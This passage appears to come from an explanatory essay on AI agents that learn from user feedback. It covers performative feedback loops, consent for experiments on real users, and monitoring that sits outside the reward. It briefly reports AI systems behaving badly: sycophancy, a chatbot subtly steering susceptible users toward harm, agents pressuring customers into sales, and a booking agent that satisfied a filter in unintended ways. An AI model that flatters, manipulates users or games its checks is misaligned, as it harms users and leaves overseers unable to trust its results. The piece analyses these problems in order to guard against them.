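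None of these studies retrained the AI on the changed users, so they support only half of the loop. They still reveal limits in two of the firm's tools. The policy improvement theorem assumes that the way customers respond is fixed, so it can't guarantee that a new version is better once that version has changed how they respond. An A/B test has a related problem, because both groups have usually spent months with earlier versions. It can show which version these users now prefer, but not whether they would be better off if the earlier versions had been different.

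Testing every version on the same people adds another bias. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a company that tests a route planner on selected users in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. Each test version changes the routes those users take, so the next version is trained on a sample that earlier versions have altered. Choosing new test users each time would reduce the problem, although they too will have used the version already released to the public.

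### Experimenting on real people

Finding underrated replies requires sending messages that may be bad, which can harm customers as well as lose sales. The logs count a sale as a success even if the customer was pressured into buying an unsuitable kitchen. The risk is greater when an agent gives advice about health or relationships, because one bad reply may do harm that no later version of the agent can undo.

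Companies handle consent in different ways. Han and colleagues report that an internal review board judged their study to pose minimal risk, and that they analysed conversations without identifying details under the platform's terms of service. After the sycophancy incident, OpenAI planned to test some updates on volunteers first. Williams and colleagues didn't repeat their experiment on real users, partly because of the ethical problems.

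Accepting general terms of service is weak evidence that someone agreed to receive a deliberately unusual reply. Volunteers have made a clearer choice, but they may be more experienced or enthusiastic than other users, so their reactions are a less reliable guide to how others would react. Avoiding experiments isn't clearly safer, because an untested release exposes everyone to its mistakes. It seems reasonable to vary tone or question order among ordinary users, but to require specific consent and outside review when a bad reply could cause serious harm. An agent should not experiment on someone who appears to be in crisis.

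Small tests expose fewer people to possible harm but easily miss rare harm. If a new style of reply seriously harms one user in 1,000, a test with 400 users has only a 33% chance of including a single case. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 users, and someone still has to recognise the harm when it happens. Expert review and tests with simulated users should therefore come before tests with real users, even though neither can reliably predict how real users will react.

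### Checks outside the training signal

Monitoring works best when it measures something the reward leaves out. Cursor counted edits and found a problem that its reward had encouraged, and Han and colleagues found the needless goodbyes by reading replies and counting words. For the renovation firm, cancellations, refunds and complaints would expose the Christmas promise, even if they arrive too late to train the next version.

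An average score can miss harm that is concentrated in a small group. In the therapy example, a chatbot that harms every susceptible user and nobody else looks fine in 98% of conversations. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting flagged conversations from the training data, because general benchmarks may never include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. But the language model they used as a judge was much better at detecting open encouragement of harm than subtle steering, so people also need to read some of the conversations, including ones that no filter has flagged.

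Sharma and colleagues used a large-scale monitoring system that summarised patterns across conversations without showing researchers the raw text. They found an apparent rise in potentially disempowering exchanges among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but couldn't establish whether new models, different users or growing trust had caused it. Because the system examined each conversation separately, they also couldn't follow a person who came to regret a decision weeks later.

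A check also loses value once developers start optimising against it. If they add it to the reward, the agent can learn to satisfy it in unintended ways, as the booking agent did with the filter. Repeatedly adjusting a model until it passes has a similar but slower effect. A firm can keep some conversations and reviewers out of this process and use them only for a final check before a release, but this helps only if that check can stop the release. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good, which will sometimes mean holding back a harmless update that users would have liked.
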